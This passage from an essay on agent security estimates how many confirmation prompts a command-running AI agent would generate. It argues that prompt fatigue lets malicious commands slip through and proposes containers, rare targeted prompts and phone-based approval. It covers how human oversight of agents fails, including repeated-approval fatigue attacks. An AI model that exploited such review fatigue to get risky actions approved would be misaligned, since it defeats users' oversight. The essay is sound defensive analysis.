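Most of these defences depend on the user reading something, and people read prompts less carefully as they see more of them. Even with the interrupting alert in Li and colleagues' study, participants reported a problem in only a quarter of encounters, and they saw the alert during a single session.

Suppose an agent runs 100 commands on each of 250 working days, in the same mix as Weng's ordinary commands, plus one malicious command during the year. The user would get about 24,000 prompts, and the malicious command would still have a 10% chance of not triggering one. If the system prompted only for named dangers, the user would get about 2,200 prompts a year, or nine a day, but the chance of a prompt for the malicious command would fall to about 30%. In both cases, at most one prompt a year would be for a malicious command, so the user would have little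 reason to read each one carefully.

Apple's paste warning avoids much of this problem because it is rare. Someone who hasn't used Terminal for a month will seldom see it, and it appears just as they are about to do something unusual. An agent's designer could likewise let the agent work freely inside a container and have it ask the user only before it installs software outside the container, uses a credential or sends data to a new recipient. The container would limit the damage from commands that nobody reviews, provided it held no valuable secrets. Users who need the agent to work with their real mail and files would still see prompts fairly often.

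If prompts were rare, a stronger trusted path could also be justified. Weng suggests confirming actions through a separate channel, such as the user's phone. Malware on the Mac can't draw on the phone's screen or close its applications. Few people would pick up their phone for 96 commands a day, but they might for one installation a month. The phone would have to show the real action and its source, because a bare request to tap "Approve" can fail even on a separate device. Criminals with a stolen password sometimes send sign-in requests to the owner's phone repeatedly until the owner approves one.
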